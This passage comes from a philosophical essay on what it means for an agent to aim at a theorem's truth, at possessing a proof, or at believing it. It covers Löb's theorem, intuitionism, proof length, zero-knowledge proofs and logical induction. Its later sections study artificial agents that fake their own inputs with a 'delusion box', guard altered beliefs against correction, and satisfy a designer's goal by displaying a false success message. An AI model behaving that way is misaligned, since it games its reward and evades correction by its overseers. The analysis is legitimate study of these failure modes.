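Löb's theorem, which played a part in the five-and-ten problem, states exactly when it can have this:

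F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A if and only if F ⊢ A.

One direction is trivial. If F proves A, it also proves that A holds if anything else does. The other direction follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A but doesn't prove A.
2. Then F plus the axiom ¬A is consistent, because a contradiction there would amount to a proof of A in F.
3. The enlarged system contains ¬A, so it can run the implication in step 1 backwards and prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), "F doesn't prove A".
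4. By the reasoning in step 2, which the enlarged system can follow, this means that the enlarged system is consistent. So it has proved its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent system.

F therefore proves "if φ is provable in F, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves, where the implication adds little. For an open conjecture φ, an agent that replaces "φ is true" with "I have a proof of φ in F" relies on the soundness of F, which F doesn't prove.

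An agent that already has a proof of φ and accepts F's axioms can conclude φ. The difficulty comes when it must decide in advance whether to rely on proofs it won't examine, such as those of another program that reasons in the same system. Researchers on artificial agents nicknamed this problem the "Löbstacle". LessWrong's *Löb's theorem* describes it as a major focus at MIRI from perhaps 2011 to 2016, and says it mattered much less after the invention of logical induction.

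An agent can look for the guarantee outside F. Standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, though the agent must then trust set theory. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency from weaker arithmetic plus a form of induction along the same ordinals that appear in the proof of Goodstein's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's second theorem allows a conclusive argument for a system's consistency, as long as the argument uses something the system lacks. So an agent may have excellent reasons to think that PA is sound, but they can't all come from PA.

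### If nothing is true until someone proves it

The argument so far assumes realism, the view that numbers have their properties whether or not anyone can discover them. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism, rejected it. He thought of mathematics as a mental activity, in which a statement becomes true only when someone has experienced its truth by carrying out a suitable construction in thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer* quotes his slogan, "there are no non-experienced truths".

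If Brouwer is right, people can make theorems true. In 1955 he used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a statement that was neither true nor false at the time. On his view, Wiles made it true in the 1990s, and anyone who had wanted it to be true had a reason to help him. Geometers would then both investigate and deliberate, whereas Aristotle thought they only investigated.

The three goals then nearly merge, because someone who completes the construction makes φ true, has a proof of it and believes it. Belief can still occur without the other two, since a hypnotist or a mistaken colleague can make someone confident without any construction. A proof in a computer file, such as a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a doubtful case. Brouwer held that language can only describe a construction after the fact, so he presumably would have required somebody to think the proof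 through, not just a checker to approve the file.

A notion of truth that depends on what people have done so far is hard to reason with. Raatikainen, in *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*, calls this position "actualism" and adapts an example from the philosopher Dag Prawitz. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It seems right that if somebody has a proof that there are infinitely many of them, then somebody knows a great deal about prime numbers. But if being true just means having been proved, we should also be able to say that if there are infinitely many twin primes, then somebody knows a great deal about prime numbers, and there is no reason to believe that.

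The British philosopher Michael Dummett raised a different problem. Intuitionists accept that a huge number nobody has tested is either prime or composite, because there is a method that would settle which. If having the method counts as having a proof, then "it is prime or it is composite" is already true. But nobody has proved either half, so neither half is true.

### If a proof only has to exist

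Most later intuitionists gave up the idea that a statement becomes true only through someone's experience. Prawitz holds that a mathematical sentence is true if a proof of it exists "in a tenseless or abstract sense", whether or not anybody ever finds it. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf similarly holds that a true statement is one that could in principle be proved. On these views, Fermat's Last Theorem was already true in 1990, before Wiles found a proof. The truth goal and the proof goal therefore differ again, because achieving the first requires only that a proof exist, while achieving the second requires the agent to have one.

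If one formal system captured every proof an intuitionist could accept, then by Gödel's first theorem some truth would have no such proof, and being true would not be the same as being provable. So no single system can contain all the proofs Prawitz has in mind. Raatikainen thinks this undermines another popular intuitionist idea, that one can recognise a proof when one sees it. No mechanical test can pick out all the acceptable axioms, so someone might follow every step of an argument and still be unable to tell whether its axioms were acceptable.

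Critics also ask what it means for an undiscovered proof to exist. Dummett objected that if proofs exist whether or not we find them, then a proof of φ either exists or doesn't, which is realism again. Prawitz answered that we can understand this "either … or" in the intuitionist way, so that asserting it requires a means of settling which half holds. Raatikainen finds this circular, because intuitionists explain "or" in terms of proof. Martino, in *Temporal and Atemporal Truth in Intuitionistic Mathematics*, agrees with Dummett that a tenseless notion of truth implies a realist view of provability.

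Saying that φ *could* be proved leads to much the same difficulty. If "could" means physically could, a shortage of paper might prevent a statement from being true. If it means that logic alone doesn't rule out a proof, then Goldbach's conjecture and its negation both meet the condition, so both would be true. If it means that a proof is compatible with the truths of mathematics, the definition presupposes the truth it was meant to explain. Csatári (2024), in *In Defense of a Constructive Truth Concept*, argues that objections like these are misdirected and that constructivism is at least as natural as realism. Either way, someone who adopts this view to bring truth within reach gains little, since an agent has no more control over a proof that exists tenselessly than over the realist's numbers.

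### Dummett's argument from meaning

Dummett tied truth to proof for a different reason than Brouwer, whose appeal to private mental constructions didn't persuade him. He started from Wittgenstein's idea that knowing what a sentence means is being able to use it correctly. Other people must be able to see that someone has this ability, or nobody could teach a language or tell whether two speakers meant the same thing. According to Pagin's *Intuitionistic logic and antirealism* (1998), Dummett argues from this requirement that meaning can't in general consist in conditions that hold or fail regardless of our evidence.

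A realist thinks Goldbach's conjecture might be true simply because every even number greater than 2 happens to be the sum of two primes, even if no proof exists. Dummett replies that a mathematician can show that she would recognise a proof or a counterexample, but nothing she does seems to show that she knows what it would mean for the conjecture to be true if no one could ever tell. He concludes that her understanding must consist in knowing what would count as a proof, so only a proof could make the conjecture true.

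This would change the logic mathematicians are entitled to use. Suppose φ implies R, and the negation of φ also implies R. Classical mathematicians conclude R, because either φ or its negation must hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that an intuitionist has to prove φ or its negation before concluding R. The truth goal also assumes that one of the two must hold, since its expected utility is an average over two cases, φ true and φ false. An intuitionist can't assume that these are the only two cases when nobody has a way to settle φ.

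A realist can reply that people understand sentences by understanding their parts. Someone who can test whether a number is prime, add two numbers and use "every" correctly has shown that she understands everything in Goldbach's conjecture, and it is unclear why she should also have to show that she understands the whole sentence. Dummett would say that this begs the question, since he doubts that anyone's use of "every" over an infinite collection shows a realist understanding of it. Gaifman (1996), in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible*, values Dummett's analyses highly but denies that a theory of meaning can lead to metaphysical conclusions.

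Another reply is that mathematicians acquire new methods of proof. In his last writings on the subject, Dummett favoured the view that a statement is true if we in fact have the means to prove it. Raatikainen imagines that Bob conjectures a statement that, like Goodstein's theorem, is beyond the methods of his day. Much later, mathematicians accept a new form of induction and use it to prove the statement. Surely Bob's conjecture was true all along, but on Dummett's view it wasn't true when he made it. It is also hard to see what would make the new form of induction correct if there was no truth about the matter until people adopted it. This seems a serious problem for Dummett's view, but not for Prawitz's, on which the later proof already existed in Bob's time.

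Hartry Field rejects realism more drastically. According to his fictionalism, there are no mathematical objects, so a truth goal that requires a number of some kind to exist fails when taken literally, however good the proof is.

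## What does it take to possess a proof?

Whether Kurt Heegner's paper gave him a proof depends on what it takes to hold one, which the definition of the proof goal left open. "The agent holds a valid proof of φ in the formal system F" could mean at least four things:

- Existence: F has a proof of φ, whether or not anyone has written it down.
- Token: a physical copy of such a proof, such as a file or a page, exists somewhere.
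- Access: the agent can retrieve or write out a copy and use it, with the time and resources it has.
- Understanding: the agent understands the proof.

If possessing a proof of φ only means that a proof exists in F, then wanting to possess one can't guide action. "F has a proof of φ" is the arithmetical sentence Prov(⌜φ⌝) from the previous section, and it is already true or false. An agent that wants it to be true has a truth goal about a statement other than φ, so for any ordinary φ, all the agent's actions serve the goal equally well. The other three readings depend on what happens in the world, so an agent can affect whether they hold.

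### The disk of all strings

An agent can create a token of a proof without helping anybody. Imagine a disk that lists every string of up to a million bits. If φ has a proof that fits in a file of a million bits (about 125 kilobytes), the disk contains a copy of it. Whoever made the disk would satisfy the token version of the proof goal for every theorem with a proof that short, without knowing any mathematics.

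The disk doesn't help its owner find any of these proofs. The owner could run a proof checker on each string in turn, but a computer can generate the strings as it goes, so the search is just as easy without the disk. An index wouldn't help either, because a string's position on the list has about as many binary digits as the string itself, so telling someone where to look would take as long as telling them the proof. The disk also has the same contents whether φ is true or false, so owning it is no evidence about φ.

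(The disk has to be imaginary. A real one-terabyte disk would fill up before it had listed all the strings of 37 bits, which is less than five letters of ordinary text.)

The owner lacks access to the proof. Access comes in degrees, because it depends on how much time and effort the agent can spend. A person has access to a proof they have never read if it is in a textbook on their shelf, but may have none if they encrypted the only copy and lost the key.

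If searching were easy, the disk's owner would be much better off, and so would everyone else. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes the letter at length. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to n, or even n², a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick an n so large that if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. Gödel thought such a machine entirely possible.

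Computer scientists now call Gödel's problem NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where a proposed solution is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class translates into it, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the number of steps the machine needs is at least proportional to n, a bound too weak to rule out what Gödel had in mind. In the same paper, Buss argued against Gödel's machine from the premise that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. The premise is plausible, but anyone who shared Gödel's optimism would reject it.

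### Proofs too long to write down

Some proofs exist in the abstract but could never have a token. The philosopher George Boolos published a striking example in 1987, under the title "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets it out in full. It has five premises about the positive whole numbers, a function f and a property D:

1. f(n, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
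3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has D.
5. If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This is obviously right, since D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to any number.

The trouble is the size of f(5, 5). The premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ. The next function, f(3, x), is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

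First-order logic, the usual logic for formal proofs, can express statements about all objects but not about all *properties* of objects. The obvious first-order proof goes from 1 to f(5, 5) one step at a time. Boolos estimated that any proof in a standard first-order system would have at least f(4, 4) symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. If lemmas, or "cuts", are also forbidden, the length is comparable to f(5, 5), according to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022). Allowing lemmas doesn't make the proof short enough to write out, because the useful lemma is about all properties, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that first-order logic can't express it.

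Second-order logic can, and its proof takes less than a page:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set.
2. If x is in N, so is f(1, x), because f(1, 1) is 2 and each further step adds 2.
3. If f(n, x) is in N for every x in N, the same is true of f(n + 1, x), because its first value is 2 and f(n, ·) produces each later value from the one before.
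4. Four uses of step 3 take us from f(1, x) to f(5, x). So f(5, 5) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the things that have D form an inductive set. So f(5, 5) has D.

Benzmüller and colleagues found that automated provers could discover the lemmas for a proof like this by themselves once someone supplied one or two definitions, such as that of "inductive". One prover then needed only a few milliseconds.

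The choice of system affects whether an agent can possess a proof, as well as whether the proof exists. Goodstein's theorem has no proof in PA. Boolos's inference has a first-order proof, and anyone who follows the second-order argument can be confident of that, because every valid first-order inference has one. But an agent that wants the first-order proof will never get it, because it is too long to write out. If the agent had wanted a second-order proof instead, it could have finished in an afternoon.

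Gödel had described the general phenomenon in 1936. Arithmetic comes in levels. The lowest is about numbers only, the next is also about sets of numbers, the next also about sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel stated that moving up a level drastically shortens some proofs. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length k at the higher level but no proof as short as g(k) at the level below. He never gave a proof of this. Others proved versions that measure length in symbols, and Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for Gödel's own measure, the number of steps, in arithmetic with the usual addition and multiplication.

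PA can't prove its own consistency, but for any particular n it can prove "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof must have at least about n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number above 0. If n is f(5, 5), the statement is true and fits on one line, but its shortest proof in PA is too long to fit in the universe.

Ketland also gives a more everyday example. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. A proof that uses numbers and functions takes only a few lines, but Ketland estimates that a first-order proof without them would probably take more than 100 million symbols. He uses such cases against philosophers who, like Hartry Field, deny that numbers exist. Field holds that mathematics only shortens arguments that we could make without it. Ketland replies that the long versions are impossible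 to carry out in practice, so these philosophers can't explain how we know that the inferences are valid. His objection seems weak in the case of the houses, because a computer can easily store 100 million symbols, but it is much stronger in Boolos's case.

### What a questioner could get out of you

Cryptographers have a precise definition of something close to access. They often need to know whether one party in a conversation, the prover, has a piece of information, called a witness, such as a password or a proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested in the 1980s that the prover "knows" a witness if someone could efficiently compute it using the prover. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, turned this into a definition that applies to every prover, including one with unlimited computing power.

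The definition involves an imaginary program called a knowledge extractor. It can put any question to the prover, and it can also return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. Let p be the probability that the prover convinces an ordinary questioner, and let κ be the "knowledge error", roughly the probability that someone could do so without knowing a witness. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find a witness within an average of

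|x|ᶜ / (p − κ)

steps, where |x| is the length of the statement and c is a constant. So a prover who convinces people only rarely may still know a witness, but it takes longer to extract. If κ is 0, the limit for a prover who succeeds once in a thousand attempts is 500 times the limit for one who succeeds half the time.

The owner of the disk of all strings fails this test, because the disk doesn't help them answer better than anyone else could. Someone who keeps a proof in a drawer and refuses to discuss it also fails, because Bellare and Goldreich meant to define the knowledge that a prover demonstrates, which may be less than the prover has. The definition doesn't require the prover to understand the proof, or even to believe φ.

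### Showing that you have a proof without showing the proof

A prover can demonstrate this kind of possession while revealing nothing else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), show how to do it with a colouring problem. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. Three-colouring a graph means giving each point one of three colours so that joined points always differ. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but anyone can check a finished one.

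Suppose the prover has a three-colouring and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing it. Each round goes as follows.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout, for example. The prover then puts the new colour of each point into a locked box with that point's number on it, and hands over all the boxes.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
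3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that they contain two different colours from the permitted three.

If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one edge must be wrong. With E edges, the verifier finds a fault with a probability of at least 1/E. A cheat therefore survives k rounds with a probability of at most (1 − 1/E)ᵏ. For a graph with 100 edges, this gives:

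| Rounds | Highest chance that a cheat survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ |

Goldreich and colleagues use E² rounds, which brings the chance below e^(−E).

The verifier learns nothing about the colouring because each round shows only two different colours in random order. The prover reshuffles the colours every time, so the verifier can't combine what they saw in different rounds. The verifier could have produced a similar record alone, so the record wouldn't convince anyone else. They would guess an edge, put two different colours at its ends and rubbish in the other boxes, and keep only the rounds where the guess matched the edge they then picked. This makes the protocol a zero-knowledge proof, which means that anything the verifier can efficiently compute after the conversation, they could also have efficiently computed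 after hearing from a trusted source that a colouring exists.

An extractor could get the whole colouring. It would ask about one edge, return the prover to the moment before the question, and ask about another edge with the same boxes still on the table, repeating this until it had opened every box.

All this assumes that the prover can't predict the verifier's choices or change what is in a box, and that the verifier can't see inside. On a computer, encrypted messages take the place of the boxes. Each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't change a colour after hearing the question. The prover's secret is less safe, because anyone who could break the encryption could learn it. Suitable encryption exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

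Three-colouring is NP-complete, so the method works for mathematical proofs too. Anyone given a proof of φ in F with at most n symbols can quickly check it. A mechanical procedure turns φ and n into a graph that has a three-colouring if and only if φ has such a proof. It also converts any such proof into a colouring and any colouring back into a proof. The prover can then run the protocol on this graph. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes the result as highly convincing, though not absolutely certain, evidence that the theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof.

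Suppose the verifier trusts F and starts with a credence of 0.7 in φ. After enough rounds, their credence is very close to 1. If they had a belief goal, they have gained almost 0.3. If they wanted a token to exist somewhere, they have learned that it does, because the prover has one. But if they wanted access to a proof, they still don't have it. They know that a search through all strings of up to n symbols would succeed, but this is the same hopeless search that the owner of the disk faces.

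A long proof becomes a graph with a huge number of edges, so the colouring protocol is more useful for explaining the idea than for checking serious mathematics. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) developed a more practical method for proofs in Lean, which replaces the conversation with a single short message. Their example is a proof that a secret program is safe. The owner may want to show that they have such a proof, but publishing it could reveal part of the program.

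### Understanding a proof

A person can have a proof in front of them and still not have what they wanted. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a massive computation, caused much controversy. Thurston thought this was because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realising that a list of primes wasn't really what you wanted.

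Understanding is harder to define than access. Thurston illustrates it with the derivative from calculus, which one can think of, for example, as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The differences start to disappear when someone translates these ideas into formal definitions. He also says that when he reads a paper in a field he knows well, he looks for the idea, and that once he has it he could often write out the details more easily than he could follow the author's version. This suggests a rough test. Someone who understands a proof, unlike someone who only has a copy, can fill in a missing step, explain it in another way or use its idea on another problem.

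Thurston's own career shows that mathematicians can lose their understanding of a subject even while its proofs remain in print. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. He partly blamed his papers, which relied on background and insights that few readers shared. By the time he wrote the essay, he believed that few mathematicians understood anything close to what specialists had once known.

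Thurston's later work on three-dimensional spaces had the opposite problem. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's complaint that he had delivered "a grand insight" with "beautiful but insufficient hints". Thurston replied that he had had "a clear and complete flow of ideas, including details", and that he never had trouble producing the details of things he had proved. If so, he possessed a proof by the cryptographers' standard, because a persistent questioner could have got it out of him, but Jaffe and Quinn wanted it written down.

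Feeling that you understand an argument doesn't guarantee that it is valid. Thurston mentions that experts quickly came to believe that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The theorem was true, but that version of the proof had a gap. Kempe's readers presumably felt that they understood his argument, too. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* warns that Thurston, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. So an agent that wants to understand a proof also needs some way of checking that it *is* a proof. Checking isn't enough either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the checks on the 17-million-line proof establish that the code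 proves the statement but don't explain the proof.

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagines an oracle that can immediately tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. He thinks this would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The oracle would be ideal for an agent with an accuracy goal, but an agent that wanted understanding would get little from a bare "yes" and might well keep looking for more proofs of φ after finding one.

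## What would an agent do to believe a theorem?

An agent with a belief goal needs high credence in φ, but it doesn't need a proof. Honest mathematics brings it no closer to that goal on average, while directly changing its own mind can achieve the goal completely.

### Why honest inquiry doesn't pay

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in φ and can run a computer search for counterexamples. The search has a 50% chance of finding one if φ is false and will find none if φ is true.

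- With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the search finds a counterexample and the agent's credence drops to 0.
- With probability 0.8, it finds nothing and the agent's credence rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The average of the later credences is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is where the agent started. This is no accident. Suppose an inquiry must have exactly one of the results e₁, e₂ and so on. If the agent is coherent, meaning that its credences obey the laws of probability, and it updates on whatever it learns, its expected later credence is

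Σ P(eᵢ) × P(φ | eᵢ) = Σ P(φ and eᵢ) = P(φ).

A more powerful search would spread the possible credences further apart, but it wouldn't move their average.

An agent whose utility is c(φ), its credence in φ, expects to gain nothing from the search, and expects a loss if electricity costs money. The hypnotist's offer is worth 1 − p, where p is the agent's present credence, so it is worth most to an agent that thinks φ is almost certainly false. An agent that wants φ to be true is indifferent between searching, hypnosis and going fishing, but one that wants to believe φ prefers hypnosis.

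Someone who wants to believe φ might hope for a gentler method, such as reading only what its supporters write. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar for people trying to believe in God. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work for a reader who knows what she is doing. A juror knows before the prosecution speaks that it will present only incriminating facts, so those facts give her reason to become more confident of the defendant's guilt only if they are more damning than she expected. Similarly, a mathematician who reads only papers by believers in φ should become *less* confident if their arguments are weaker than she expected.

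Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the inquirer should expect it, on balance, to increase her evidence's support for the claim. He argues that nobody can knowingly and intentionally conduct such an inquiry. His definition concerns evidence rather than the resulting belief, so it leaves out some tricks that do change beliefs. Someone who knows that typography sways her could print the case for φ in a clean font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. Someone who wants to think she is popular could ask a friend to tell her so in a year's time, if she knows she will forget having asked. These tricks count as belief tampering because they depend on bad reasoning or lost information. As the second example shows, a tamperer may also have to tamper with her memory, because she would discount testimony she remembered arranging.

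### Aiming for 95%

Some belief goals have a threshold. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if its credence in φ is at least t, and 0 otherwise. If t = 0.95 and its current credence is 0.6, its utility is 0, so it has a reason to investigate. But honest investigation can give it only a limited chance of reaching the threshold.

Let q be the probability that the agent ends up with a credence of at least t. Those outcomes alone contribute at least q × t to its expected later credence, and the other outcomes can't contribute less than 0. The total has to equal the present credence p. So q × t ≤ p, or

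q ≤ p / t.

Here that is 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

The agent can reach this limit with a test that is slightly less than conclusive. Suppose the agent knows that a test always passes φ if φ is true, but also passes it 7.9% of the time if φ is false. The chance of a pass is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.079 = 0.632, and a pass raises the agent's credence to 0.6 / 0.632 = 0.95. A conclusive test would pass φ only 60% of the time, so the agent gains about three percentage points by choosing the less reliable test.

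Economists know this result from a two-person case in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor always wants a conviction, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full outcome. His best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants (0.3 / 0.5), although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

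An agent with a threshold belief goal is both the prosecutor and the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The limit of p / t depends on their assumption that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal what he finds. If the agent can reliably set its own credence to 0.95, it is certain to succeed, instead of succeeding 63% of the time. If it started with a credence of 0.1, its best honest chance would be under 11%, but editing would still be certain to work.

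Choosing when to stop doesn't raise the limit either. Salow discusses an inquirer who stops as soon as the evidence passes her threshold. This can improve her chances compared with stopping at a fixed time, but sometimes the evidence never reaches the threshold, and her overall chance of success is still at most p / t.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the shape of the prosecutor's payoff determines how much he should reveal, and the same is true of an agent informing itself. Suppose the agent's utility is c², where c is its credence in φ, so that increases in credence matter more the closer it is to certainty. At a credence of 0.6, a conclusive inquiry has an expected utility of 0.6 and no inquiry has one of 0.36, so the agent will want to know whether φ is true. If its utility is √c instead, a conclusive inquiry still has an expected utility of 0.6, but no inquiry has one of 0.77.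 The agent will then refuse to inquire even if it takes no effort, like a patient who doesn't want to hear the diagnosis. So some belief goals favour honest research over doing nothing. But whenever more credence is better, a credence of 1 has the highest utility, so the agent will prefer a reliable hypnotist to any inquiry that might leave it less than certain of φ.

### Reasoners who haven't worked everything out

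Coherence is a strange thing to assume about a mathematician. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent assignment of probabilities gives probability 1 to everything provable in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so a coherent agent with a belief goal about a provable φ would already have achieved it. Only a reasoner that falls short of coherence can be unsure of φ, and the averaging argument might fail for such a reasoner. Pure mathematics is mostly "armchair inquiry", which works out what one's existing evidence supported all along, and Salow acknowledges that his formal arguments don't straightforwardly cover it.

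The post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how badly the argument can fail. It models a mathematician as a program that assigns probabilities to statements and updates them on each new theorem in the usual way. No such program can already tell all the theorems of Peano arithmetic from all the statements that it refutes. This leaves an opening for a "troll", who wants to raise the mathematician's credence in an unsettled statement φ:

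1. The troll finds a statement c that is refutable, but which the mathematician thinks is at least 50% likely if φ is false. The post proves that there always is one.
2. Since c is refutable, "if c, then φ" is a theorem, by the same rule about false premises that caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem. The troll shows the mathematician a proof of it.
3. The mathematician rules out the cases where c is true and φ is false. These had at least half of the probability that φ is false, and none of the probability that φ is true. The odds on φ therefore at least double.

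A mathematician who starts with a credence of 0.6 in φ has odds of 3 to 2. Four such theorems raise the odds to at least 24 to 1, or a credence of at least 0.96. The reverse trick lowers the odds, so the troll could move the credence up and down at will until somebody settles φ, without ever lying or giving an invalid proof.

Trolls are a smaller concern in the post than mathematicians who mislead themselves by the order in which they look at proofs. An agent with a belief goal would have a reason to do this on purpose. It could search for theorems of the form "if c, then φ" and avoid refutations of c. Every step would look like ordinary mathematics, but it would still be belief tampering, because the path the agent takes doesn't depend on whether φ is true. Someone at MIRI objected that the mathematician should take into account how the troll picks the theorems, much as Salow's juror does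 with the prosecution. This seems right, but the post doesn't have a good way to model it.

Logical induction, which prices statements like stocks, largely closes this loophole. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires, roughly, that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from the prices. If the price of φ were predictably going to rise, a trader could buy today and sell later, so predictable rises can't go on for ever.

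*Logical Induction* (2016) proves two theorems that replace the averaging argument. The first is that today's credence comes to match the credence the reasoner expects to have on a given later day. The second concerns self-trust. Very roughly, the reasoner's credence in φ, supposing that its later credence in φ will be above t, is at least t. Multiplying by q, the chance that it will have such a credence, again gives q × t ≤ p, approximately.

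The theorems hold only approximately, because they are about long sequences of statements and the errors shrink only as the sequence goes on. They don't guarantee anything about the credence in Goldbach's conjecture on a given day, so an agent might find a predictable drift in its credence in one statement and exploit it for a while. The theorems also describe the credences that the method itself will calculate, so they don't cover one that somebody has overwritten. A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, describes logical induction as untrollable but not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution. In the long run, a reasoner of this kind can expect roughly no help from honest mathematics in reaching a belief goal, but hypnosis would help as much as before.

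### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied a cruder kind of self-deception, in an artificial agent that can control its own inputs. They based the agent on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent's sensors. Initially, it passes everything on unchanged.

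Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | Gets utility for | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to show something predictable |
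| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | No |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists, so the question is how sure they have to be before they use it. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward that the reward-seeker gets without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume that a world without a box would give the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

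P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 switches by the time P passes 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. One that already gets 0.9 may not switch until P reaches about 91%. But exploring can bring P as close to 1 as you like, so an agent will eventually have a reason to switch unless it already gets the maximum reward.

The goal-seeker needs much less persuading. Its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it takes m steps for the box to display a faked success and l steps to reach the goal honestly. Faking is worth at least P × 2⁻ᵐ and the honest route is worth 2⁻ˡ, so the agent will use the box at the latest when

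P > 2^(m − l).

If the fake takes m = 3 steps and the honest route takes l = 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128 (about 0.8%). An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of a box would try the fake. Hard goals make this worse because they increase l without changing m.

The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because it can't learn anything from the box. The box's display depends on the agent's own program and is compatible with every environment that contains a box. To find out which of these environments it is in, the agent has to look at the world. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to eventually behave the same way. They claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it might still try it. They also call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs,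 but the main reasoning is simple enough to be convincing.

Their paper then considers an environment that can damage the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a box has unlimited reward for as long as its code survives. They argue that, in a simple case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent that only wants to survive. Similarly, an agent that wanted to *go on* believing φ would presumably set its credence to 1 and then guard against anyone who might change it back. It wouldn't fear counterexamples, though, because it would be certain that there weren't any.

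### Putting the three goals through the box

The box doesn't affect whether φ is true, so an agent with a truth goal gains nothing by using it. But a designer who tried to build such an agent could easily give it a goal about messages instead, for example by awarding a utility of 1 whenever the message "φ is true" appears on the screen. The box can display that message in one step.

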